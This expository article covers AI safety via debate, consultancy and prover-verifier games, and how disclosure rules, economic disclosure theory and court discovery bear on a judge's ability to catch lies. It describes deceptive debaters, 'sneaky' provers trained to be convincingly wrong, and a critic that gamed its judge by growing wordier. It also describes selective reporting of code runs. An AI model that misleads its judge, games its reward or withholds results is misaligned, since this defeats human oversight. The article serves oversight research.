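# Information disclosure rules in adversarial AI oversight: what each side and the judge may see

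## The protocols and who can see what in them

Adversarial oversight is a group of methods for checking an AI system's answers when the person responsible cannot easily check them alone. AI systems argue for or against an answer, or try to convince a checker of it, before a judge. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides which answer is right, and the decision may settle a single question or serve as the reward that trains the systems. Both uses require choosing a disclosure rule, which sets who may or must see which evidence, messages and reasoning, and when.

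These methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce what they rate highly. This goes wrong when the raters can no longer tell good work from bad. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Sometimes the judge lacks time more than skill. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying experts to read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of work at OpenAI in late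 2019, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each agent maximises its own chance of winning. Agents get no direct reward for being right, and the hope is that winning and being right will coincide.

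In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because the debaters follow only one branch of the tree of possible arguments, the one they each think decides the matter. A debate can therefore be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind cited debate's theoretical properties as its reason for hope in the method.

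In the original proposal the debaters choose what to argue, but most later experiments assign the sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave one debater the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question and the other an incorrect one. At the end, the judge assigned a probability to each answer, and each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability assigned to its own answer. The judge's score was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for every extra round. This rewarded the judge for being honest about uncertainty and for stopping when further debate was unlikely to help.

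Another version has a proposer and a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both roles on mathematics problems. "Alice" writes a solution and "Bob" criticises it. A weaker model, frozen during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remainder, before penalties for long or badly formatted turns.

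In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline, a single consultant argues for one answer, with no opponent, while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model that knows more than its rater actively tries to mislead the rater. Their judges reached 74% accuracy under consultancy and 84% under debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also studied "open" versions, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argues for the answer it would choose itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

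### Cross-examination and prover-verifier games

Cross-examination is an addition to debate. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters avoided refutation by being vague, then claiming to have meant whatever suited them. They therefore let a debater question separate copies of its opponent, each taken from the moment the opponent made the statement in question, and quote the answers to the judge. Because the copies cannot communicate, a debater that has not settled the details of a false story will tend to give conflicting answers. The judge still decides the debate, and the rewards do not change.

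Prover-verifier games come from complexity theory, where an interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited but trustworthy verifier. The verifier corresponds to the judge. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, had neural networks play both roles. The prover reads a problem and sends one message to the verifier, which reads both and gives an answer. Training rewards the verifier for being correct and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is the correct answer. In one task, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that location.

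In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models solving school mathematics problems. They prompted one prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover is rewarded for solutions that are correct and convincing, the sneaky one for solutions that are incorrect and convincing, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell them apart. Because the verifier never sees the two sides' solutions together, they consider their set-up closer to consultancy than to debate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a variant that gives the sneaky prover the correct answer, so that it knows what to avoid without having to solve the problem first.

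### The four choices in a disclosure rule

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, describe all these protocols as sets of message channels. An agent sees only the messages in channels it belongs to, and a schedule determines who may send what, and when. This is a useful way to compare protocols, but every agent in their games starts from the same problem in full view, and in practice a designer also controls the evidence and what the sides learn about the judge. So a disclosure rule involves four choices:

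- what the judge sees of the evidence;
- what each side sees of the other's material;
- when messages become visible;
- what the sides know about the judge.

Protocols differ widely in how much of the evidence they let the judge see. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, which the debaters read and the judge did not. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so a round could show the judge at most about 1.8% of a story of average length. In the formal model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge and both debaters receive the same input, although the judge may not have time to go through all of it.

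An opponent's material can mean its evidence, its messages or its private reasoning, and a designer may set a different disclosure rule for each. Debaters normally read each other's messages, and in the story experiments they also had the same source. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues let the model reason before answering and hid that reasoning from both the judge and the other player. Irving and colleagues, by contrast, had suggested giving each debater the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

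Timing rules cover when the judge sees speeches as well as the order in which debaters speak. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write at the same time in every round because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns, but withheld each pair of speeches from the judge until both were in, because the liar often took longer to write and the delay alone could have revealed who was lying.

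Protocols also differ in what the sides know about the judge. Michael and colleagues showed debaters the judge's current probabilities after every turn, along with written comments. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' prior beliefs but did not share these with the sides. Withholding such information is less effective than it appears when the judge also supplies the training reward, because the model learns the judge's habits by trial and error. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues in 2026, the critic exploited the judge's preference for wordy text. Its output grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the researchers had to impose word limits.

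The table gives the usual settings, with debate split according to whether the judge can read the source.

| Protocol | Evidence the judge sees | What each side sees of the other's material | When messages become visible | What the sides know about the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over a hidden text | Arguments and checked quotes, not the source | Same source, all submitted arguments, no private reasoning | Openings together, then in turn; some versions together throughout | Varies; sometimes comments and current probabilities |
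| Debate with shared material | Everything the debaters were given | All submitted arguments, no private reasoning | Together in each round, or in turn | Often nothing specific; in training, whatever the rewards reveal |
| Consultancy | The adviser's arguments, plus quotes if there is a hidden text | No opposing side | Judge and adviser alternate | The judge's questions |
| Cross-examination within a debate | Also the answers a debater chooses to quote | Answers from copies of the opponent; the copies cannot see each other's | Questions follow the statement they concern; the judge sees answers once quoted | As in the surrounding debate |
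| Prover-verifier game | The problem and one proposed solution or proof | Usually nothing; the verifier scores each prover separately | One message, then the decision | In training, which solutions the verifier accepts |

### Evidence, assertion and two kinds of gap

Everything a debater sends the judge is either verifiable evidence or a bare assertion. Verifiable evidence is material whose authenticity the judge can confirm, so a debater can withhold it but cannot fake it. The judge must take a bare assertion on trust. For example, a house seller who says the roof has never leaked is making an assertion, but a roofer's guarantee is verifiable evidence if the buyer can ring the roofer to confirm it.

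In experiments with hidden texts, the verifiable evidence is usually a verified quote, a passage that software has matched exactly against the source. The match shows only that the words appear in the source, so the opponent has to point out when a quote is irrelevant or when the next sentence reverses its meaning. Irving and colleagues were explicit that debate needs some evidence of this kind, since two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

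The other distinction is about why the judge needs help. Under an information gap, the debaters have seen something the judge has not. Under a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters know more or reason better. In the house example, there is an information gap if the seller has a surveyor's report that the buyer has never seen. There is a capability gap if both have read the report but only the seller, a structural engineer, can tell whether a crack it describes is dangerous. Showing the buyer the report closes only the information gap.

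Experimenters began with information gaps because they were easy to make. In 2018 no model could out-argue a person, so Irving and colleagues proposed hiding something from the judge to give the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues objected that hiding a text imitates only one sort of advantage, since a superhuman system would also differ from its judge in reasoning and knowledge. So they added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Kirchner and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues, also rely on differences in model strength, without privileged material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate can help a judge when nothing is hidden from it, but only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge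 checks what the critic says.

### What the honest side needs in order to refute a lie

The 2018 proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Their cat-and-dog game shows how refutation is supposed to work. Both debaters see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal a single pixel, which cannot be faked. Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, defending "dog", has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice reveals to win.

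Bob's story must be consistent, because anyone who can read the transcript can point out a contradiction, even without seeing the photograph. But if Bob lies consistently, Alice has to see the photograph to know that he invented the grass and which of his claims to challenge. She also has to be able to show the judge the relevant pixel, or the judge will have two confident descriptions and no part of the picture to check them against. If only Bob had seen the photograph, Alice couldn't tell whether the green patch was an eye, even if she were just as clever and honest.

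The same condition sits inside the mathematics. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm *H* that looks at a question *q*, a statement *x* from Alice and a reply *y* from Bob, and returns 1 if Alice wins. With best play Alice wins a two-step debate exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Adding steps adds alternating quantifiers, and with a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge checking a lone answer can reach only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. The "∀*y*" assumes that if a damaging reply exists, Bob will find it. When the flaw in Alice's statement lies in a document that only Alice has read, the reply exists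 and Bob has no way to find it except by luck. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs debaters of roughly equal strength, which they propose to secure by using the same network for both. Two copies of one network are equal in ability. They are not equal opponents if only one of them has the file.

In Irving and colleagues' small experiment with handwritten digits, both debaters saw the whole image, but the rules limited what they could show the judge. The judge, a simple classifier, saw only six pixels, three chosen by each debater. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. Most of the lies that still succeeded passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters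 could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, never the black background. So the honest debater could not disprove an 8 by revealing a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke, even though it could see the spot.

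## Deciding whether disclosure has to be compelled

An honest debater can refute a lie about a document only if it can see that document. The simplest remedy is to make each side hand over everything it has, but then someone must define what counts as relevant and check that both sides comply. Compulsion may not be necessary, because a party with favourable evidence has its own reasons to show it. Economists have studied this question since about 1980. Their models concern salesmen, company managers and lobbyists, but they resemble adversarial oversight in that the parties know more than the judge, each wants a particular decision, and they hold verifiable evidence.

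### Why a party might reveal everything

A house seller has a surveyor's report that grades the roof from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and every grade is equally common. Buyers know that all sellers have such a report, can check that a report is genuine, and pay more for a better roof. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect a 3, the average, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing their reports. Once they do, a silent seller's roof can only be a 1, 2 or 3, so buyers expect a 2, and sellers with a 3 gain by disclosing. That leaves sellers with a 1 or a 2, an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 disclose as well. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, buyers end up treating silence as proof of the worst roof, although nobody has been forced to disclose.

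Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more the buyer buys. His report can be precise, vague or empty, but never false. Write θ for the product's quality, *x* for the salesman's data and *r*(*x*) for what he reports when he has that data. He could always reveal everything, so in equilibrium his actual report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would:

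E[θ | *x*] ≤ E[θ | *r*(*x*)] for every *x*.

A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so both sides of this inequality average out to the same number, the quality the buyer expected at the start. If the report ever made the buyer too optimistic, the right-hand average would be higher. So the two sides are equal, and the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman's 1980 working paper on warranties with essentially the same argument.

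The proof depends on what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means that the buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with the report. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it only just meets the standard. The buyer must also be willing to listen. In another equilibrium, which Milgrom excludes as unreasonable, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman has no reason to say anything useful. When the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported.

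### When the judge cannot tell whether a party holds evidence

Milgrom points out that his model assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the amount of data uncertain but does not pursue the idea. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) takes up the problem to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding information or has none.

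The house market shows why this stops the unravelling. Suppose only half of all sellers have had a survey, and a seller cannot prove that no survey exists. Out of every ten sellers, five have no report and roofs that average 3, and the other five have one roof of each grade. If the surveyed sellers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, the roofs of the seven silent sellers average (5 × 3 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.6. Surveyed sellers with a 3 or better still gain by disclosing. Those with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, because buyers cannot distinguish them from sellers without a survey, so the unravelling goes no further. Buyers are right to estimate 2.6, but they overpay for the bad roofs and, on average, underpay for the unsurveyed ones.

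How much sellers withhold depends on how plausible it is that they have no information. If nine sellers in ten have a survey, a roof whose seller says nothing is worth about 1.7, and only sellers whose survey shows a 1 withhold it. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, considers investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. A designer of AI oversight can sometimes give the judge this knowledge, for instance with a log of the files each debater has opened. The judge would then know that a debater had opened a file and not mentioned it, but not whether the file mattered.

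Real judges also have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and many do not. Laboratory studies of voluntary disclosure have found less unravelling than the theory predicts, because the people receiving the information are too optimistic about what the other side has left out. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) describes these studies and an experiment in which Sheth tried to solve the problem by having senders compete. Sheth found competition led to more disclosure and left receivers better off, even though they were hardly any better at interpreting silence.

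### What an opponent adds

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) test the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If the judge is sophisticated and knows the parties' motives and the kind of facts at issue, competition may be unnecessary, since unravelling works on a single party. If the judge lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally sufficient, because two parties who both dislike a fact will both withhold it. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, they find that competition can reduce or even remove the need for a sophisticated judge.

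*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that the condition for full revelation is that, whatever the facts are, some party wants the judge to know them. If the judge is about to settle on a mistaken view, some party would do better if the judge knew the truth. That party has the proof and will produce it. No mistaken view can survive, so full revelation is the only equilibrium.

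This requires little of the judge, who has to understand the evidence and act on it but doesn't have to know what evidence exists or work out why someone is silent. It requires much more of the parties, because for each important fact, someone who gains by revealing it must have it in a form the judge can verify. Giving both debaters the same source does much to meet this condition.

### A worked example

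A small example shows how much compelling disclosure can help. A judge must choose between two answers that are equally likely to be right. Each advocate argues for one answer and has a 60% chance of holding a document that proves which answer is right. That chance doesn't depend on which answer is right or on what the other advocate holds. Advocates can hide documents but cannot forge them.

The first case has a single advocate, who argues for answer A. In 30% of cases (0.5 × 0.6), A is right and the advocate can prove it, so the judge decides correctly. In the other 70% the advocate is silent, either because A is right but the advocate has no document (20%) or because A is wrong and the advocate has no document or hides the one it has (50%). A judge who reads nothing into silence still thinks the two answers equally likely and has to guess. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the error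 rate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

A judge who interprets the advocate's silence correctly knows that A is right in only 20 of every 70 silent cases, or about 29%, and therefore rejects A. This judge is wrong only when A is right and the advocate has no proof, which happens 20% of the time.

If an opposing advocate is added, the advocate for the right answer, whichever answer that is, has the document 60% of the time and shows it. In the remaining 40% of cases both advocates are silent, because the advocate for the right answer lacks the document and the other has nothing that would help its case. Silence from both sides is equally likely whichever answer is right, so even a sophisticated judge learns nothing from it. Both kinds of judge have to guess in those cases, and are wrong in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of all cases.

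Finally, if each advocate must give its opponent any document it holds, the advocate for the right answer lacks proof only when neither side started with it. This has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The judge guesses in those cases, and the error rate falls to 8%.

The same reasoning works for any probability *p* of holding a document:

| Arrangement | Error rate | With *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
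| One advocate; judge reads nothing into silence | (1 − *p*/2)/2 | 35% |
| One advocate; judge reads silence correctly | (1 − *p*)/2 | 20% |
| Two opposed advocates; either judge | (1 − *p*)/2 | 20% |
| Two opposed advocates who must share documents | (1 − *p*)²/2 | 8% |

In this example, adding an opponent helps exactly as much as replacing a naive judge with a sophisticated one. Compulsory sharing brings out proof that only the wrong side holds, which neither of those changes can do. The gain over two advocates who keep their own documents is *p*(1 − *p*)/2. It is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when each side has a 50% chance of holding the document, and it shrinks towards zero when documents are very rare or almost universal.

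The size of the gain also depends on the two advocates having different documents. If they always have the same ones, as when both debaters read the same story, the advocate for the right answer already has whatever its opponent has, so the error rate is 20% with or without a sharing rule. If only A's advocate ever has documents, the opponent can never prove anything, and a judge who infers nothing from silence again errs 35% of the time. A sharing rule would lower that to 20%.

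Assuming equal odds often overstates how well the sophisticated judge would do. Suppose that A starts with an 80% chance of being right and a single advocate argues for it. If the advocate stays silent, A's chances fall to about 62%, so the judge still accepts A and is wrong 20% of the time overall, however well it interprets silence. Forcing the advocate to show the judge its document would reduce the error rate to 8%.

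Several other assumptions favour disclosure: a document settles the question completely, the judge understands it, the honest advocate recognises its importance, and the dishonest advocate obeys the sharing rule. Real evidence is often partial or open to dispute, and a debater that receives a thousand files may not find the one that matters.

### When the parties choose what to find out

In the example, whether a party has evidence is a matter of luck. Often, though, a party can look for evidence by commissioning a study or running a test. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed in a model that competition can make parties reveal less when they choose which tests to run and the results automatically become public.

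They imagine two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient, independently of the other. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if the better drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either publish nothing or let every patient find out how well its drug works. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from company 1 and from company 2.

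| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 publishes nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only company 1 reveals, it gains the cautious patients for whom its drug works, but loses the many undemanding patients who learn that it doesn't work for them. Publishing nothing is better for each company whatever the other does, so neither reveals anything. If the two colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would reveal. If each company could also test its rival's drug, each would be willing to publish what it found about the other's, and full revelation would become an equilibrium.

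Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a general condition from this. They call a situation "Blackwell-connected" if each party, whatever the others do, can on its own bring about any more informative outcome that the group could achieve. When this condition holds, competition never leaves the judge with less information than collusion would. When it fails, collusion is more informative for some preferences the parties might have. In a debate, meeting the condition means letting each side present evidence about the opponent's answer as well as its own. Limiting each debater to the case for its own answer would recreate the drug companies' problem.

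The theorem also requires that tests use none of the parties' resources, that the parties have no private information when they choose tests, and that they choose at the same time. If they choose in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking the other into revealing something worse. The judge must be able to take in everything the parties send, so that neither can hide good evidence among useless messages. AI debaters can produce a lot of text with little effort, so this last condition is hard to meet without a length limit.

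Automatic publication matters less when the judge knows which tests each party ran. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), each party sees its own results privately and decides what to tell the judge, in messages that the judge can verify. More competition still never makes the outcome less informative. But the judge in this model sees which tests each party ran, and so knows when someone is withholding a result. Dye's problem arises when the judge doesn't know that the test took place. A debater that can run code in private and report only the successful runs is in the same position as Dye's manager. A public log of its runs would show the judge when it is withholding a result, as Gentzkow and Kamenica assume.

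Their general condition covers parties with any preferences. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, obtain a stronger result for direct opponents, as in debate. In this model, the parties run independent tests, so no party can tailor the errors in its test to those in its opponent's. Typically, every equilibrium reveals the truth completely. When there are only two possible answers, this happens whenever the parties care at all about what the judge believes.

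Either side can choose to reveal everything, so neither will accept less than it would get under full revelation. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, each must therefore get exactly that amount in equilibrium. If the judge were still left uncertain, then at some of the judge's possible beliefs one side would do better than under full revelation and the other worse. Ravindran and Cui show that at least one side could then gain overall by choosing a test that moved the judge towards beliefs favourable to it often enough. So partial revelation cannot be an equilibrium.

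This result depends on the parties having a good choice of tests. If they have only a very limited set, the result fails, and competition between direct opponents can reduce what the judge learns. A version of it still holds when each party has just one kind of test but can repeat it as often as it likes, as when a company can choose only how many clinical trials to run. Debaters with tools, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, come closer to these conditions than debaters who can only quote from files they were given.

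### When misreporting is possible at a cost

All these results assume that nobody can lie about the evidence. If lying carries no penalty and the judge can check nothing, two parties with opposed interests cannot convey any information. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) studies an intermediate case. Two perfectly informed parties each report a number to a judge, who then picks one of two options. Positive numbers favour one option and negative numbers the other. Either party can misreport, but the penalty grows with the report's distance from the truth.

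The game has equilibria in which the judge always decides correctly, but they require the judge to react oddly to an unexpected pair of reports, by believing that one party deliberately harmed its own cause. Vaccari instead imposes some modest conditions. For example, a higher report must not lower the judge's opinion of the option it supports, and the judge must not suspect a party of a lie that would hurt the party more than it could possibly help. These conditions leave essentially one equilibrium, in which the judge gets only part of the information.

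In that equilibrium, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When they recommend different options, the judge knows that at least one report is false and that the truth lies between them. If the parties are evenly matched, the judge follows the more extreme report and is sometimes wrong. When the penalty for lying rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie, big lies are more likely than small ones. Raising the penalty for one party also makes its opponent reveal more.

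Making debaters hand over their material helps less if they can alter it first. Verifying quotes prevents misquotation, but debaters can still distort summaries and descriptions. How strongly they are deterred from doing so depends on how often the opponent or the judge catches it, and on the penalty.

### A laboratory test of one sender against two

Wu and Ye ran an experiment with people to test whether adding an opponent brings out more information. They recruited 197 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, 92 for games with one sender and 105 for games with two. Each group took part in seven sessions of 30 paid rounds. Participants kept the same role throughout a session but played with randomly chosen partners in each round.

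In every round, the computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue ones. A receiver, who plays the part of the judge, earned money for correctly guessing the ball's colour. Nobody saw the ball. In the one-sender game, the sender was paid whenever the receiver guessed red, and chose one of three detectors. The full detector always showed the right colour. The partial detector showed red for every red ball and for 20% of blue balls. The third detector showed nothing. The receiver saw which detector the sender had chosen and what it showed.

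In theory the sender should choose the partial detector. It shows red 44% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), compared with 30% for the full detector. When it shows red, the ball is red 68% of the time, so the receiver should guess red. In the two-sender game, a rival who was paid when the receiver guessed blue moved second, after seeing the first sender's detector and its result. The rival's partial detector sometimes showed blue for a red ball. When two partial detectors disagree, the receiver should guess blue, because blue balls are more common. The first sender should foresee this and choose the full detector, so that the receiver always learns the colour.

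Competition between senders helped, but not by much. Wu and Ye measured informativeness as the chance that an ideal guesser would be right given what the receiver saw. It averaged 87.9% with one sender and 95.6% with two, where theory predicts 100%. Receivers' actual guesses were right 86% of the time with one sender and 93% with two. Both increases were statistically significant.

First senders didn't become much more open, however. They chose the full detector 25% of the time when alone and 34% of the time when they had a rival, an increase that was not statistically significant. Even with a rival, their most common choice was the partial detector, at 48%. About 73% of the improvement in informativeness came from what the rival added, and 27% came from more informative choices by the first sender. Some people often picked the useless detector and may not have understood the game. When Wu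 and Ye excluded them, the split was roughly even.

Mistakes by the other players explain much of the shortfall. When two partial detectors disagreed, receivers made the better guess only 77% of the time, and rivals often failed to choose the detector that would have hurt the first sender most. As a result, first senders earned about the same from the partial detector as from the full one. An opponent pushes a debater to be open only if the judge reliably punishes evasion, so a judge who often misses good rebuttals during training would weaken that pressure.

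The experiment tests only part of the theory. A sender could choose a poor detector but could not hide a result or its choice of detector, so the receiver always knew how much the sender had tried to find out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where the receiver cannot tell whether a party is withholding a document.

### Rules for choosing a winner

In the setups discussed so far, the judge decides by weighing whatever the parties show. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) examines what a judge can achieve by announcing in advance a rule for who wins. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage were associated with higher or lower productivity, and asks two economists with opposite biases for four historical examples each. The politician checks every example, and an economist who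 submits a false one immediately loses.

Both economists can find four genuine examples, so the politician learns nothing from seeing four. But if one has 32 to choose from and the other only 8, the politician can exploit the difference by announcing a preference unrelated to economics, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to be able to meet it. A well-designed rule lets the politician measure how much choice each side has without reading all the evidence.

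Heckett and Conitzer define three classes of game. In all three, the facts determine which arguments each side can make, the two sides each play one argument simultaneously, and the judge's rule gives each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. A set of four examples counts as a single argument.

- In a **common knowledge debate game**, each side knows which arguments are open to both. The two sides may look different to the judge from the start, and some mistakes may matter more than others.
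- A **common knowledge distinguishing debate game** is a special case in which the sides look alike in advance, and each is equally likely to be the one that should win. The error is the probability that the wrong side wins.
- A **private information distinguishing debate game** has the same ingredients, but each side knows for certain only its own arguments.

When the arguments are common knowledge, the judge can use a rule based on random highlighting. The judge highlights a random selection of possible arguments for each side, and a highlighted argument always beats one that isn't highlighted. For each pair of highlighted arguments, the judge fixes the winner in advance by tossing a coin. If the weaker side has *Y* highlighted arguments available, any one highlighted argument on the stronger side beats all of them with probability 2^(−*Y*). If the stronger side has *X* of these, the chance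 that none of them does so is

(1 − 2^(−*Y*))^*X*.

With *Y* = 2 and *X* = 20, this is about 0.3%. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, and the one with 8 can form only 70. For these numbers, Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

To win this way, the stronger side must know which arguments its opponent has, so that it can choose one that beats them all. When this information is private, the judge can rank all possible arguments for both sides in a single random order and announce that the higher-ranked one wins. Each side then plays its highest-ranked argument and doesn't need to know anything about its opponent. If the right side has *w* arguments and the wrong side has *l*, the wrong side holds the highest-ranked of these with probability *l*/(*w* + *l*). For the economists this is 70/36,030,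 or about 0.19%, which is still small but more than 50 times the error that Heckett and Conitzer guarantee when the arguments are common knowledge.

The gap grows with the right side's advantage. With common knowledge, the achievable error falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in *w*/*l*, but with private facts it falls only in proportion to *l*/*w*. Heckett and Conitzer construct private-information games in which every rule has an error of at least *l*/(2*w*), so no rule can always improve on that rate.

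These rules are a long way from practical use. With 200 historical periods, the politician would have to specify a table of winners with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns, and the economists would have to work out their best replies. Deciding whether any perfect rule exists is NP-complete in all three classes, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The approach also assumes that the right side has more valid arguments, which may be false when a wrong answer is easy to support with many superficially relevant facts.

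Giving a debater more material does carry a risk in the model. Extra arguments for the right side can increase the error when there are private facts, though never with common knowledge. Heckett and Conitzer show the increase with a version of rock-paper-scissors. The wrong side receives one of the three moves at random, and the right side receives only the move that beats it. The usual rules then pick the right side every time. If the right side instead receives all three moves but isn't told which one its opponent has, it no longer knows which to play, and under any rule the wrong side wins at least one time in six.

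## Deciding what each side must give its opponent

Competition between opposing parties does not bring out a document held only by the side that is wrong. Courts address this through discovery, in which each party obtains relevant material from the other before trial. Lawyers have spent decades working out what a party must hand over, what it may keep and what should happen if it cheats, and many of the same questions arise in debates between AI systems. The jury in a jury trial corresponds to the judge in a debate, because it decides the facts. The presiding court's role is closer to that of the person who designs and runs the debate.

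### What US civil courts require

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery in US federal courts. Under the current text, in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, each party must first disclose some information without being asked. It must name the people, and supply or describe the documents, that it may use to support its case, normally within 14 days of a planning conference. It cannot delay because its own investigation is unfinished or because the other side has failed to comply.

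This initial disclosure covers only material that helps the side disclosing it. A company defending a claim over a faulty brake must disclose a test report it plans to rely on, but not one that found the fault. The injured driver has to request that second report. Rule 26 lets a party obtain anything relevant to either side's case, as long as it is not privileged (as confidential legal advice is) and the request is proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

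A party that withholds a document as privileged or as trial preparation must say so and describe the document well enough for the opponent to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. Since amendments took effect on 1 December 2025, Rule 26 has required the parties' discovery plan to cover when and how they will provide these descriptions (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, *Amendments to Federal Rules*, 2025). A list of withheld documents partly solves the problem in Dye's model, where outsiders cannot tell whether a silent party has anything to hide.

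A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign each disclosure to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that it is complete and correct. A party that later learns of a significant mistake or omission must correct it. Rule 37 sets the penalties. A party generally cannot use evidence that it failed to disclose, and the court may tell the jury about the failure. If a party disobeys a discovery order, the court can treat disputed facts as established, bar a claim or defence, or enter judgment for the other side. An evasive answer counts as a failure to answer. When a party loses electronic files that it should have kept, the court may presume that they were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

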